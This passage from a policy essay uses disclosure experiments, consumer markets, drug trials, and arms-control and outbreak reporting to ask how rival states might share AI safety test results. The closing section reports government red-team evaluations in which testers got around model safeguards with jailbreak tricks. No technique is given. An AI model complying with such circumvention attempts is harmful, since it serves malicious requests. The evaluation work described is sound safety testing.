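Some senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception averse, passed up the chance to mislead. They showed their best balls when the urn was red, but avoided showing the As they had when it was yellow. In the game with three balls out of fifty, they made up 17% of senders and earned an average of 51 points a round, while senders who always showed their best balls earned 65. In the game with three out of ten, they made up 9% of senders and earned 32 points, compared with 60 for those who always showed their best balls.

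Because of these senders, receivers learned more from reports from the largest pools than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues think this may help reconcile two older findings: senders usually reveal more than the theory predicts in cheap-talk experiments, and less in experiments with verifiable disclosure. In most verifiable-disclosure experiments, the theory predicts full disclosure, so a scrupulous sender cannot reveal more than predicted.

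B shouldn't count on such scruples. A student in an experiment decides alone what to disclose, but a safety report passes through several offices, and a minister can overrule a scrupulous official. A government may also see misleading a rival as part of its job.

### What the experiments suggest about mandates

Requiring senders to show as many balls as they are allowed to would make almost no difference when they choose from ten or fifty, because they already do so. When senders have only one ball, the requirement ends concealment. In simulations of this case by Farina and colleagues, the correlation between receivers' answers and the truth stayed at 0.32 if receivers kept answering as before, and rose to 0.34 if they instead interpreted each ball correctly on average.

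The gain is small partly because the rule also forces deception-averse senders to show an A drawn from a yellow urn, which they would otherwise have withheld. The gain would be larger with fewer such senders, so if governments are less averse to deception than students, the simulation understates what a mandate would achieve between A and B when selection isn't possible.

Farina and colleagues also conclude that making senders show more evidence always benefits the receiver, but their results support this only in part. With ten balls drawn, raising the limit from one ball to three increased the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. With fifty drawn, the correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, a fall small enough to be chance. B would probably learn little more from a treaty requiring A to show three test results instead of one if A could choose them from fifty.

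Deversi and colleagues recommend that any duty to disclose include a duty to be precise. They also think a precision rule could be useful where no duty to disclose is possible. A regulator often can't tell whether a silent firm has any information, but it can see that a report is vague. Similarly, B could refuse to accept "below the danger threshold" as a result without knowing anything about A's other tests. But Deversi and colleagues acknowledge that a vague report may honestly express uncertainty, in which case an exact figure would make the receiver too confident. A rule for AI tests would therefore have to let A report a margin of error.

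None of these experiments let senders choose whether to learn the number. They therefore leave out strategic ignorance, which in theory is the main drawback of a duty to disclose.

### From students to governments

In all four experiments, the receiver knew that the sender held a result, so silence always meant that the sender had chosen to withhold it. King and Wallin (1991) instead studied sellers who might have no information. According to Hagenbach and Saucet, unraveling failed more often in that experiment when the seller was less likely to be informed, as Dye's model predicts. Deversi and colleagues, however, cite the same work as evidence that unraveling becomes complete after enough repetition. Both accounts could be true if repetition led to full disclosure only where buyers were fairly sure that the seller had information. The experiment also used an auction with several buyers,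 and Jin and colleagues caution that other biases could affect what sellers disclose in auctions.

In the laboratory, a receiver who treated silence as uninformative was making a mistake. When A is silent, B may be right to give it some benefit of the doubt, because A may have no result to report or may have a military reason for secrecy. The experiments can't show how much benefit of the doubt B should give.

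B's intelligence analysts are trained to be suspicious, and they have more time and more colleagues to consult than a student at a computer. They may well avoid the simplest mistake, drawing no inference from silence. Hagenbach and Saucet found that receivers with better test scores were more sceptical, which is some evidence that ability helps. But the Harvard receivers didn't improve when the stakes rose, so the importance of the subject may not be enough to make B's analysts accurate. They also have to estimate how often A hides a middling result, which they can't do from general suspicion alone.

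Analysts could create some feedback for themselves by writing down what they infer from each of A's omissions and checking it later, when A releases a model's weights or a former employee talks. But accidents and leaks tend to expose omissions that hid a danger, while omissions that hid nothing attract no attention. Analysts who learned only from the exposed cases would therefore come to think that A's silence is worse news than it is.

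Analysts may also lean toward suspicion, because one who misses a hidden danger will probably get more blame than one who raises a false alarm. The leaders who read their reports may lean toward trust if they have invested in an agreement with A. The experiments cannot show which tendency would win, and A doesn't know either. If A thinks B's leaders have a fair chance of overlooking an omission, it has a reason to leave out its mediocre results as well as its bad ones, as the Harvard senders did when they hid their 2s.

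## Evidence from consumer markets and clinical trials

Companies deciding what to tell their customers have more at stake than students in an experiment. If unraveling worked fully in markets, only the worst products would go without a label, a grade or a review. Economists have tested this in markets where disclosure was voluntary, and in two cases also after the law required it.

### How far voluntary disclosure went

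American food makers could choose whether to put nutrition labels on most products until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 led to mandatory labeling. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared salad dressings before and after the change, using their labels and supermarket sales data. Under the voluntary system, every low-fat dressing had a label and most fattier ones did not, so shoppers could correctly infer from a missing label that a dressing was higher in fat.

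The unlabelled dressings still differed widely in fat, though, so unraveling had stopped early. If shoppers had assumed that every unlabelled dressing was among the fattest, makers of the leaner ones would have gained by labelling them. Mathios found that sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly when labels became compulsory.

That loss doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive. They may have correctly guessed the average fat content of unlabelled dressings and still underestimated that of the fattest ones. In the running example, if A hides every score below 0.4, B correctly estimates a silent A's score at 0.2 on average. A duty to disclose would then halve the concession to an A with a score of 0.1, although B had made no mistake.

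Health insurers disclosed less than the salad dressing makers. *Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) studied health maintenance organizations (HMOs), American insurers that limit which doctors their patients can see. From 1991, HMOs could apply for accreditation from an independent body that published its decisions, including refusals. The fee was $10,000, and preparing for the review cost another $20,000 to $90,000. By the end of 1998, 36% of HMOs had applied. These HMOs covered 69% of HMO patients, so larger HMOs were more likely to apply.

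The same body also invited HMOs to publish standard statistics, such as how many patients they screened for breast cancer, and charged them nothing to take part. Only about 30% did so each year from 1996 to 1998. *Competition and health plan performance* (Scanlon, Swaminathan, Chernew and colleagues, 2005) found that HMOs that made their data public scored significantly higher than those that did not, both on medical care and on patients' ratings.

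### Do customers see through silence?

Film studios usually show films to critics before release, but sometimes they withhold them. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) examined 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States from 2000 to 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them, or about 12%. Critics later gave these films an average score of 30 out of 100, and none reached 67.

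If audiences drew the right conclusion from the missing reviews, a film withheld from critics should earn about as much as a reviewed film of the same quality. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) estimated that withheld films earned 10% to 30% more at the American box office. In the 2013 paper, they also compared withheld films with reviewed films that studios had been about equally likely to withhold, and found a difference of 35% to 55%.

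Two other findings suggest that audiences had expected too much. Viewers rated films withheld from critics about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable films that critics had reviewed. Withholding a film also brought a smaller advantage in countries such as Mexico, where films usually opened after the American reviews had come out.

Studios might instead withhold bad films with excellent trailers, which would attract audiences with or without reviews. Brown and colleagues expected studios to spend heavily on marketing such films, but withheld films with unusually large marketing budgets earned less than other withheld films. They still don't claim to have proved that withholding a film increases its revenue. The revenue advantage is clear only from 2006, when studios began to withhold about 18% of films instead of 6%. They suggest that audiences learned to be suspicious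 more slowly than studios learned how trusting audiences were. A could likewise learn how trusting B is if B didn't question a few omissions.

Restaurants in Los Angeles County benefited from a different mistake. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card at once, but others took months to adopt the rule, and display was voluntary there until they did.

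*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) uses inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards existed, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where restaurants had to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. Where display was optional, revenue rose by 3.3% for restaurants with an A, and the results for those with a B or C were not statistically distinguishable from that gain.

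Jin and Leslie think that diners misunderstood the rules. News reports had stressed that restaurants must display their cards, so diners may have assumed that a restaurant without one was still waiting for its first inspection under the new system. A restaurant with a B grade could then hide its card and pass for an untested one, as in Dye's model. In the first quarter of 1998, the assumption would usually have been right, since restaurants spent about 85% of that period without a card to show. By the last quarter, that share had fallen to 4%. If testing spreads as quickly in state A, state B's estimate of the chance that A holds a result will soon be out of date.

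### What compulsory disclosure changed

The optional cards still did much of the work of the compulsory ones:

| Change after the cards arrived | Display compulsory | Display optional |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | +4.4 points | +3.3 points |
| Hospital admissions for foodborne illness | −20% | −13% |

These estimates allow for other changes in how inspectors scored restaurants. The fall in admissions matters because scores could have risen without any kitchen becoming cleaner. Admissions could also have fallen because diners moved to cleaner restaurants, but Jin and Leslie conclude that this does not fully explain the fall.

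Jin and Leslie warn against reading the small gap between the two columns as support for unraveling, because restaurants in the slower cities could see that display would probably become compulsory there too. During 1998 the share of restaurants in cities with compulsory display rose from under 5% to 80%. Jin and colleagues say in their paper on the Harvard experiment that many restaurants did not post their grades until they had to. If A and B expected a treaty to require safety reports soon, they might start publishing early, and an observer could mistake this for proof that the treaty was unnecessary.

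The grades also seem to have changed how inspectors behaved. Before 1998 the scores formed a smooth curve, but afterwards a large spike appeared at exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. Some restaurants may have cleaned up just enough to reach it, but Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Staff at an AI safety institute might be tempted to do the same if a leading national company fell just below a pass mark and a rival government would see the result.

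Dranove and Jin describe similar problems elsewhere. Garages that test car emissions can attract customers by passing cars that should fail, and many local authorities therefore send anonymous testers to them. Where several certifiers compete, a seller can collect ratings from all of them and show only the best, which biases the published ratings even if each certifier is unbiased. A could do this with auditors.

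Compulsory disclosure can also lead firms to improve the reported number at the expense of what it is supposed to measure. Publishing death rates may encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. When a rule covers only one aspect of quality, firms may invest in that aspect and neglect the others. A state that had to report on biological risks but not on deception might likewise move its safety researchers from deception to biological risks.

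### Why firms stop short

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic unraveling result and note that disclosure could be incomplete if any one of them fails. Theorists have focused on the cost of disclosure, competition between sellers, and consumers who miss or misread the information.

The cost of disclosure explains only part of the evidence. An HMO might well have thought accreditation too expensive, but a restaurant already had its card, and showing critics a finished film costs very little. Mathios describes labelling as a low-cost way to disclose. Even among HMOs, the scheme that was free to join attracted no more participants than the expensive one, though collecting the statistics may have taken some effort.

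Competition helps to explain which HMOs disclosed. Jin found that HMOs with more competitors were less likely to disclose on average. The earliest disclosures came from the most competitive markets, but by the end of 1998 a smaller share of insurers disclosed there than elsewhere. Jin argues that an HMO discloses to stand out from rivals that don't, so it gains less once others have disclosed. Dranove and Jin add that disclosure can start a price war when it makes products easier to compare. States don't compete on price, but a government that wanted to be known as the only open one would have less reason to publish once a rival had.

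Naivety best explains the films, since audiences seem to have overrated the ones that studios withheld. It is a less convincing explanation for salad dressing, because not everyone thinks fat is bad. The basic theory assumes that all buyers want more of the same quality. A maker of rich, creamy dressing may have left off the label because its customers didn't care.

Dranove and Jin also discuss markets where every product has the same problem. A cigarette company with a slightly less harmful brand won't advertise the fact, because doing so would remind smokers that every brand is harmful. Similarly, if A discovered a flaw common to all advanced AI systems, but milder in its own, publishing the comparison might win a concession from B but also turn A's voters against AI. A might then hide the result even though it was better than B's.

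No single explanation fits all four markets. In each of them, B would have to work out which explanation applied before deciding how much to infer from silence. The evidence does support a weaker rule than full unraveling: senders who disclose tend to have better results than those who don't.

### Clinical trials and the missing results

Drug trials resemble AI safety tests more closely than consumer products such as salad dressing do. A company can run several trials of one drug, each result is somewhat uncertain, and doctors may see only the trials published in medical journals. Researchers can study what was left out because companies seeking approval in the United States must submit their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not they publish them.

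*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published literature. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | | 1 |
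| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the published articles, 94% of the trials seemed to favour the drug, but according to the FDA, only 51% of the full set did. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective, on average, than the full set of trials did. Turner and colleagues could not tell how far the companies were responsible, since journals may also have rejected dull or disappointing results.

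Unraveling failed here mainly because doctors had no list of the trials that existed, so they couldn't tell when one had gone unpublished. Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had a negative or questionable result. A doctor who knew about a trial and could find no article on it would have been right to assume bad news 96% of the time.

The 11 trials published as if they were positive are a separate problem, because a suspicious reader who counted only missing trials would have overlooked them.

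### What registration fixes

A trial register is a public list where researchers describe a trial, including the main outcome they will measure, before they know the result. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered before the first patient enrolled. A 2007 US law required sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them and to post the results, usually within a year of collecting the main data.

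Registration lets outsiders count the trials, so they can notice when a result is missing. It also makes it harder for researchers to choose the main outcome after seeing the data. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the institute's researchers began to register their trials, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, only 2 did. Other things changed over the same decades, including improvements in ordinary treatment, which make it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. But a drop from 57% to 8% suggests that some of the earlier successes came from researchers' freedom to choose what to report.

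Sponsors still report many trial results late or not at all. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, audited 4,209 trials whose results were due under the American law. Sponsors had posted 41% of the results on time and 64% by the time of the audit. Compliance was not improving, and DeVito and colleagues blamed weak enforcement, although the law provides for fines that can grow by thousands of dollars a day.

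Companies were much more likely to comply than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, although companies usually have more money at stake. That is hard to explain if sponsors withhold results mainly to hide failures. A hospital researcher who has moved on to another project may never finish the paperwork. If A misses a deadline, B should allow for a similar explanation, particularly if A's institute is small and its good results are also late.

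Researchers can also register one outcome and report another. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) found differences between the two in 31% of the 147 properly registered trials examined. The changes favoured statistically significant results in 19 of the 23 cases where their effect could be determined. Anyone could have discovered these changes by comparing the article with the register, but journal editors and reviewers evidently often did not.

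A clinical trial register can't include trials that were never started. Dranove and Jin illustrate strategic ignorance with a drug company that limits its studies of side effects.

Running automated AI tests in secret and registering only the successes would be easy. Doing the same with drug trials is hard, because each trial needs patients, doctors and usually the approval of an ethics committee.

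### From firms to states

The film evidence probably exaggerates how much A could gain from B's inattention. A filmgoer who misjudges a missing review loses only an evening and the price of a ticket, so few people would study a studio's motives. B is a single, well-staffed reader with a great deal to lose. The restaurant evidence is a better warning, because even a careful reader can be wrong about whether the sender has a result to show.

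Firms also answer to regulators, but rival states don't. County inspectors decide a restaurant's hygiene grade. The FDA can demand to see a company's trials because the company can't sell the drug without FDA approval. B has comparable power over A only when A wants something B controls, such as access to B's market for A's commercial systems. B has no such power over a system A keeps for its own armed forces.

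A more attentive reader should push A to disclose more than these firms did, but the lack of a regulator lets A disclose less and makes its disclosures harder to believe. The trial registers suggest that the lack of a regulator matters a good deal. Trial sponsors faced a clear legal duty, a public list of what they had to report and the threat of a fine, and they still missed most of their deadlines.

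## How states have reported on weapons and disease

Governments have reported to each other on weapons and disease for decades, and later evidence has sometimes shown what they left out. Their duties to report have often been weaker than a drug company's. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors, and its text does not mention the annual reports from member states.

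### Reports that few governments read

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion. Each state should submit forms by 15 April on its laboratories and biodefence work, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications, laws and vaccine plants. Since 1991 the forms have also asked about past weapons programmes. A state can tick "nothing to declare" on the cover sheet, an option that the uninformed sender in Dye's model lacks. But nobody checks whether the tick is honest, so it is what game theorists call cheap talk.

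No more than half of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) reported in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024). *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) lists 106 reports for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024. A background document by the treaty's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), shows that 108 of the 189 members had already reported that year by 12 September 2025.

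The reasons for the increase suggest that most silent states were not hiding weapons. Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told delegates in August 2025 that the unit had held 55 training events since 2022 on how to fill in the forms (United Nations, 2025, unofficial machine transcript). The number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. Training would hardly have persuaded a government to report if it had stayed silent to hide a secret programme. Feakes also said that national officials had described obstacles to the unit, such as too few staff and no legal power to demand data from other ministries.

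Members also disagree about whether they have to report. They originally called the exchange "politically binding", which some read as an obligation and others as encouragement. A state that sends nothing can therefore say it has broken no promise.

Most reports are open only to other members. Shearer and colleagues found that 31 of the 104 states that reported in 2023 had made their reports public, and Feakes put the public share at 35% in 2025. The restriction mainly keeps out independent researchers, who might have done the analysis that governments neglect. Rival governments can still read the reports, since nearly every state is a member. Some experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed suspected that certain governments didn't know their reports were restricted.

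Unraveling can't begin unless someone notices what is missing, and governments make little use of their access to other states' reports. When the support unit surveyed about 60 officials who handle the reports for their countries, only 7% said they regularly looked at other states' reports, and 29% said they never did. The sample wasn't representative, but the officials were attending a workshop on the subject, so they were probably more interested than most. The support unit has four posts and no mandate to analyse what the reports contain.

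States that don't report face no formal penalty. The informal consequences also seem small, judging by the American government's annual review of whether other countries keep their arms control promises. The 2025 edition (State Department, 2025) has BWC entries on four countries: China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Iran has an entry even though it has reported regularly in recent years, which leaves at least 32 of the 35 states that have never reported without one.

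In 2022 the State Department said that China had worked on offensive biological weapons until 1987 and had not fully disclosed this, The Washington Times (2022) reported. Chinese officials had also refused, for the second year in a row, to meet American officials about it. The department was still accusing China of a failure to disclose in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). China has evidently not released the missing information, and nobody outside China can confirm how much there is.

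### A hidden programme and an open one that Moscow doubted

The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from its first round in 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Leitenberg's testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. In September 1992 a Russian deputy foreign minister admitted that the violations had continued until that March (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

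The reports had not revealed the programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist from the programme, defected and told British and American intelligence about it. The British and American governments then pressed the Soviet government in private. The officials who compiled the Soviet reports may not have known what they were omitting. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a study published by the US National Defense University, explains that the programme was even more secret than the nuclear one, because the treaty had made it illegal.

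In 1979 anthrax killed at least 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials correctly suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some Western scientists later found the Soviet explanation plausible. A government that hides an accident can benefit from outsiders who give its explanation a fair hearing, as well as from those who pay little attention.

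Soviet officials doubted a true disclosure by the United States, which gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 and then destroyed its stocks while journalists watched. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB went on telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued. The Soviet theory was that the work had moved to universities and companies, which a tour of an empty army laboratory couldn't disprove.

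FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a notice of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, mentions an American disinformation campaign that may have strengthened Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the campaign did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The episode still shows how little an honest report can achieve when the receiver already has an explanation for whatever it sees.

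The same uncertainty now surrounds Russia. Three military laboratories have remained closed to outsiders since 1992. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say that Russia may be keeping parts of an offensive programme, but that the situation may also be better than people fear.

### Two nuclear declarations

A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check. North Korea made its first declaration in May 1992, more than six years after joining. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods.

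Inspectors wiped surfaces at the site and had laboratories analyse the dust. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate. Because chemical separation removes the americium, the amount in a sample shows how long ago someone separated the plutonium. The results pointed to several operations over about three years, not one. The plutonium North Korea showed inspectors also didn't match the traces in the waste that it said came from the same operation.

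The samples proved that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. The missing plutonium could have been grams or enough for a bomb. American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, saying they were ordinary military sites, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty.

In this case the IAEA had good reason to treat North Korea's refusal as a sign that it was hiding something, because the agency already had physical evidence that North Korea had made a false statement. The UN Security Council urged North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 the United States promised it fuel oil and two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme, and postponed the question of the missing plutonium for years. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006,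 and outsiders still don't know exactly how much plutonium it had separated before 1992. Exposure deters a false report only if the sender loses by it, and North Korea arguably ended up with a better deal than it had before.

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn. It didn't mention that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before joining. Many governments suspected a past weapons programme, and in March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk confirmed it to parliament. He invited the IAEA to examine whatever it wanted.

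The inspectors compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium South Africa still had, and talked to people who had worked on the bombs. They found the evidence consistent with what the government now told them. They could not check everything, because South Africa had destroyed the weapon designs and many of the programme's documents.

De Klerk's claim that no bombs remained was the hardest kind to prove, but several things made it believable. Admitting to the bombs was embarrassing, so he had little reason to invent them. The recorded quantities of enriched uranium also had to add up. And South Africa wanted to end its isolation and no longer had a nuclear arsenal to protect, so it had little to lose by being open.

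South Africa could be open because it had already given up the bomb, whereas North Korea had not, so these two cases don't show that openness serves a state better than lying. Similarly, if state A abandons a dangerous AI system, it may willingly show state B the old test results, but B could infer little from this about how A will report on its next system. B would also lack the kind of physical evidence that helped the IAEA, because an AI safety test leaves computer records, which A can delete or edit more easily than it can remove every speck of plutonium from a laboratory.

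### What Iraq left out and what it could not prove

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to declare all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons work and its longer-range missiles, and to give up whatever the order banned. Iraq's early declarations were false. Coe and Vaynman recount that it hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years, and that they came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 over a family quarrel.

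The defection shaped how Washington interpreted later gaps. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and Coe and Vaynman say these conclusions rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had been so good at hiding things, the agencies weren't surprised to find no direct evidence. In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages. Much of it was old material, and it didn't account for weapons Iraq had once possessed. Washington took the omissions as further proof of concealment and invaded in March 2003.

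Investigators then found no such weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It had secretly destroyed many of its old stocks in 1991 and kept too few records to prove it. The American inference was wrong about the weapons but partly right about Saddam's intentions. Iraq had lied before, so it was reasonable to distrust its later statements, but not to treat a lack of evidence as confirmation that it had weapons.

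Many officials also misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons, although some analysts suggested that Iraq was trying to protect the regime. As with the secretive state in the earlier Bayes' rule example, obstruction is weak evidence of weapons if a frightened dictator without them would obstruct inspectors almost as often as one with them.

Coe and Vaynman think this kind of fear explains Iraq's behaviour. The United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Nearly all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved sites connected with Saddam's security, such as his palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to a request from inspectors would endanger the regime.

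The same office both hid Iraq's weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so an analyst who noticed which sites Iraq was protecting couldn't have told from that whether it was protecting weapons or the president. State B could face the same difficulty if one department in State A both ran secret AI projects and guarded the country's most important networks.

Postwar investigators offered another explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject it. If he had mainly wanted to keep Iran guessing, it is hard to see why he would have obstructed visits to his palaces and bodyguards in particular. But he could have had both motives, and the pattern of obstruction does little to explain why Iraq's written declarations were so poor. Missing records and the habit of concealment may explain the declarations better than either theory. The explanation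 involving Iran is plausible but too uncertain to use as a standard example of a state speaking to two audiences.

Coe and Vaynman cite Debs and Monteiro, who argue that no inspections could have proved that Iraq had stopped pursuing the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that the postwar Iraq Survey Group carried out a search of this kind at modest cost. But that group worked under military occupation, after the government had fallen. Its search showed that a thorough search was physically possible, but not that a surviving government could have permitted one.

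Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that war would have been avoided if inspections hadn't threatened Saddam's security. This assumes that the United States would have settled for disarmament. Their own account of American efforts to overthrow him gives some reason to doubt that, as does the fact that Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into palaces before the invasion. If B wants to remove A's government regardless of what A reports, disclosure may not help A, and B's complaints about omissions may be a pretext.

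### Outbreaks and the price of reporting them

A country that reports an epidemic can lose trade and tourists within days. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries restricted its food exports, and it lost hundreds of millions of dollars. After an outbreak of plague in the Indian city of Surat in 1994, airlines cancelled flights and several countries blocked imports of Indian goods. Other governments could see that reporting an outbreak had led to these losses.

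The theory applies differently to disease outbreaks. Other countries assume that a state has no unusual outbreak until they hear otherwise, so no group of states gains by reporting first, and unraveling doesn't start. The pressure to report has to come from a duty or from the likelihood that others will find out.

Until 2007 the International Health Regulations, the main agreement on reporting outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore had no duty under the regulations to report the new lung disease, later named SARS, that appeared in the south of the country in November 2002. It gave the WHO case figures on 11 February 2003, a day after ProMED, an email network for disease specialists, circulated a rumour about the outbreak.

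China then understated how far the disease had spread in Beijing. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that the city's hospitals had many more SARS patients than the government admitted. On 20 April officials raised Beijing's case count from 37 to 339, and the health minister and the mayor lost their posts. By then SARS had reached more than twenty countries. The delay spared China some losses for a few months, but the eventual damage to its travel and trade was probably greater than an early report would have caused.

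SARS helped persuade governments to change the rules. The revised regulations, in force since 2007, require a state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency, whatever the disease. They also allow the WHO to act on unofficial reports by asking the government concerned for an answer within 24 hours. If the government won't cooperate, the WHO can share what it knows with other states. The government's silence is then no longer ambiguous, because everyone knows it has received a specific question.

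In practice the WHO still depends on luck and local candour. On 31 December 2019 its office in China found a public notice from Wuhan's health authority about a cluster of pneumonia cases, and ProMED had circulated reports the day before. The WHO asked the Chinese government about the cases on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Informal sources had revealed the outbreak but couldn't tell other countries what they most needed to know, such as how easily the disease spread between people. Those countries relied on Chinese doctors and officials for that information, who had some of the evidence but also had reasons to be cautious with it.

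The revised rules did less to protect states that report outbreaks from travel and trade restrictions. Under the rules, states should not restrict travel and trade more than a health risk justifies, but the WHO can't penalize a state that does. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus soon after identifying it. Within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already in Europe. South Africa's government complained that the country was being punished for its ability to detect variants.

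Those restrictions may have been sensible for a country trying to gain a few days, but they gave other governments a reason not to report candidly. The same could happen with AI. If A reported a serious flaw in its systems, its customers might switch to systems that have the same flaw, from countries that haven't looked for it. A rule against overreacting to candid reports might therefore encourage honesty as much as a stricter duty to report would, but only if somebody could enforce it.

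### What the cases add up to

About 75 states sent no BWC report in 2024, and none of them faced a formal penalty. In the other cases, a state left something out and outsiders later learned at least part of the truth:

| What the state left out | How suspicious outsiders read it | What came out | Cost imposed by other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons programme, 1987–1992 | As a hidden programme | They were right | Private pressure |
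| North Korean plutonium, 1992 | As hidden plutonium | They were right, but the amount is unknown | Censure, then a deal |
| South Africa's past bombs, 1991–1993 | As a past or present programme | They were right about the past | Almost none |
| Iraqi weapons work, before 1995 | As hidden weapons work | They were right | Continued sanctions |
| Iraqi accounts of old stocks, 2002 | As hidden weapons | They were wrong | Invasion |
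| SARS cases in Beijing, 2003 | As a larger outbreak | They were right | Travel warnings and lost trade |

The suspicious reading was right in five cases out of six. Other states clearly inflicted heavy costs for an omission only on Iraq, and the heaviest followed the one clear misreading. (The losses from SARS came mainly from the disease, not from its concealment.)

B shouldn't conclude that silence hides something five times out of six. These cases are famous because outsiders eventually learned the truth about them. Suppose that 20 of 100 silent states are hiding a violation, and that outsiders eventually learn the truth about half of the guilty states but only 5% of the innocent ones. Of the 14 states they learn about, 10 are guilty, or 71%, although the true rate is 20%. If violations are instead very hard to uncover, so that outsiders learn the truth about 10% of the guilty states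 and 30% of the innocent ones, only 2 of the 26 known cases, or 8%, involve a violation. Without knowing how cases come to light, B can't tell whether violations are more or less common among the famous cases than among silent states in general.

The BWC is the only one of these systems in which outsiders can count the states that don't report, and even there they don't know what most of those states are withholding. The six cases also aren't independent. Two concern Iraq, and Iraq's lies before 1995 shaped how the US government interpreted the Iraqi declaration of 2002.

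The penalty for silence depended heavily on which state was silent. Iraq had lost a war and was reporting under orders from the Security Council, whose members could keep sanctions in place or, in the case of the United States, invade. Nobody could have treated the Soviet Union that way. A and B are likely to be more like the Soviet Union than like Iraq, so the harshest penalty in the table is the least useful guide to what either could expect.

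## What governments and companies have reported on AI safety so far

As of late 2026, no treaty requires a government to tell its rivals how AI systems under its jurisdiction performed in safety tests. Outsiders have to combine information from institutes' reports, companies' documents, official guidance and remarks at summits. Some of the most specific government findings are about other countries' systems.

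### Whose systems governments report on

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so Chinese scientists can repeat the test. But the center chose which tests to run and which American models to use for comparison.

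The British institute mostly tests models that foreign companies built. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but presents most results as trends rather than assessments of particular products.

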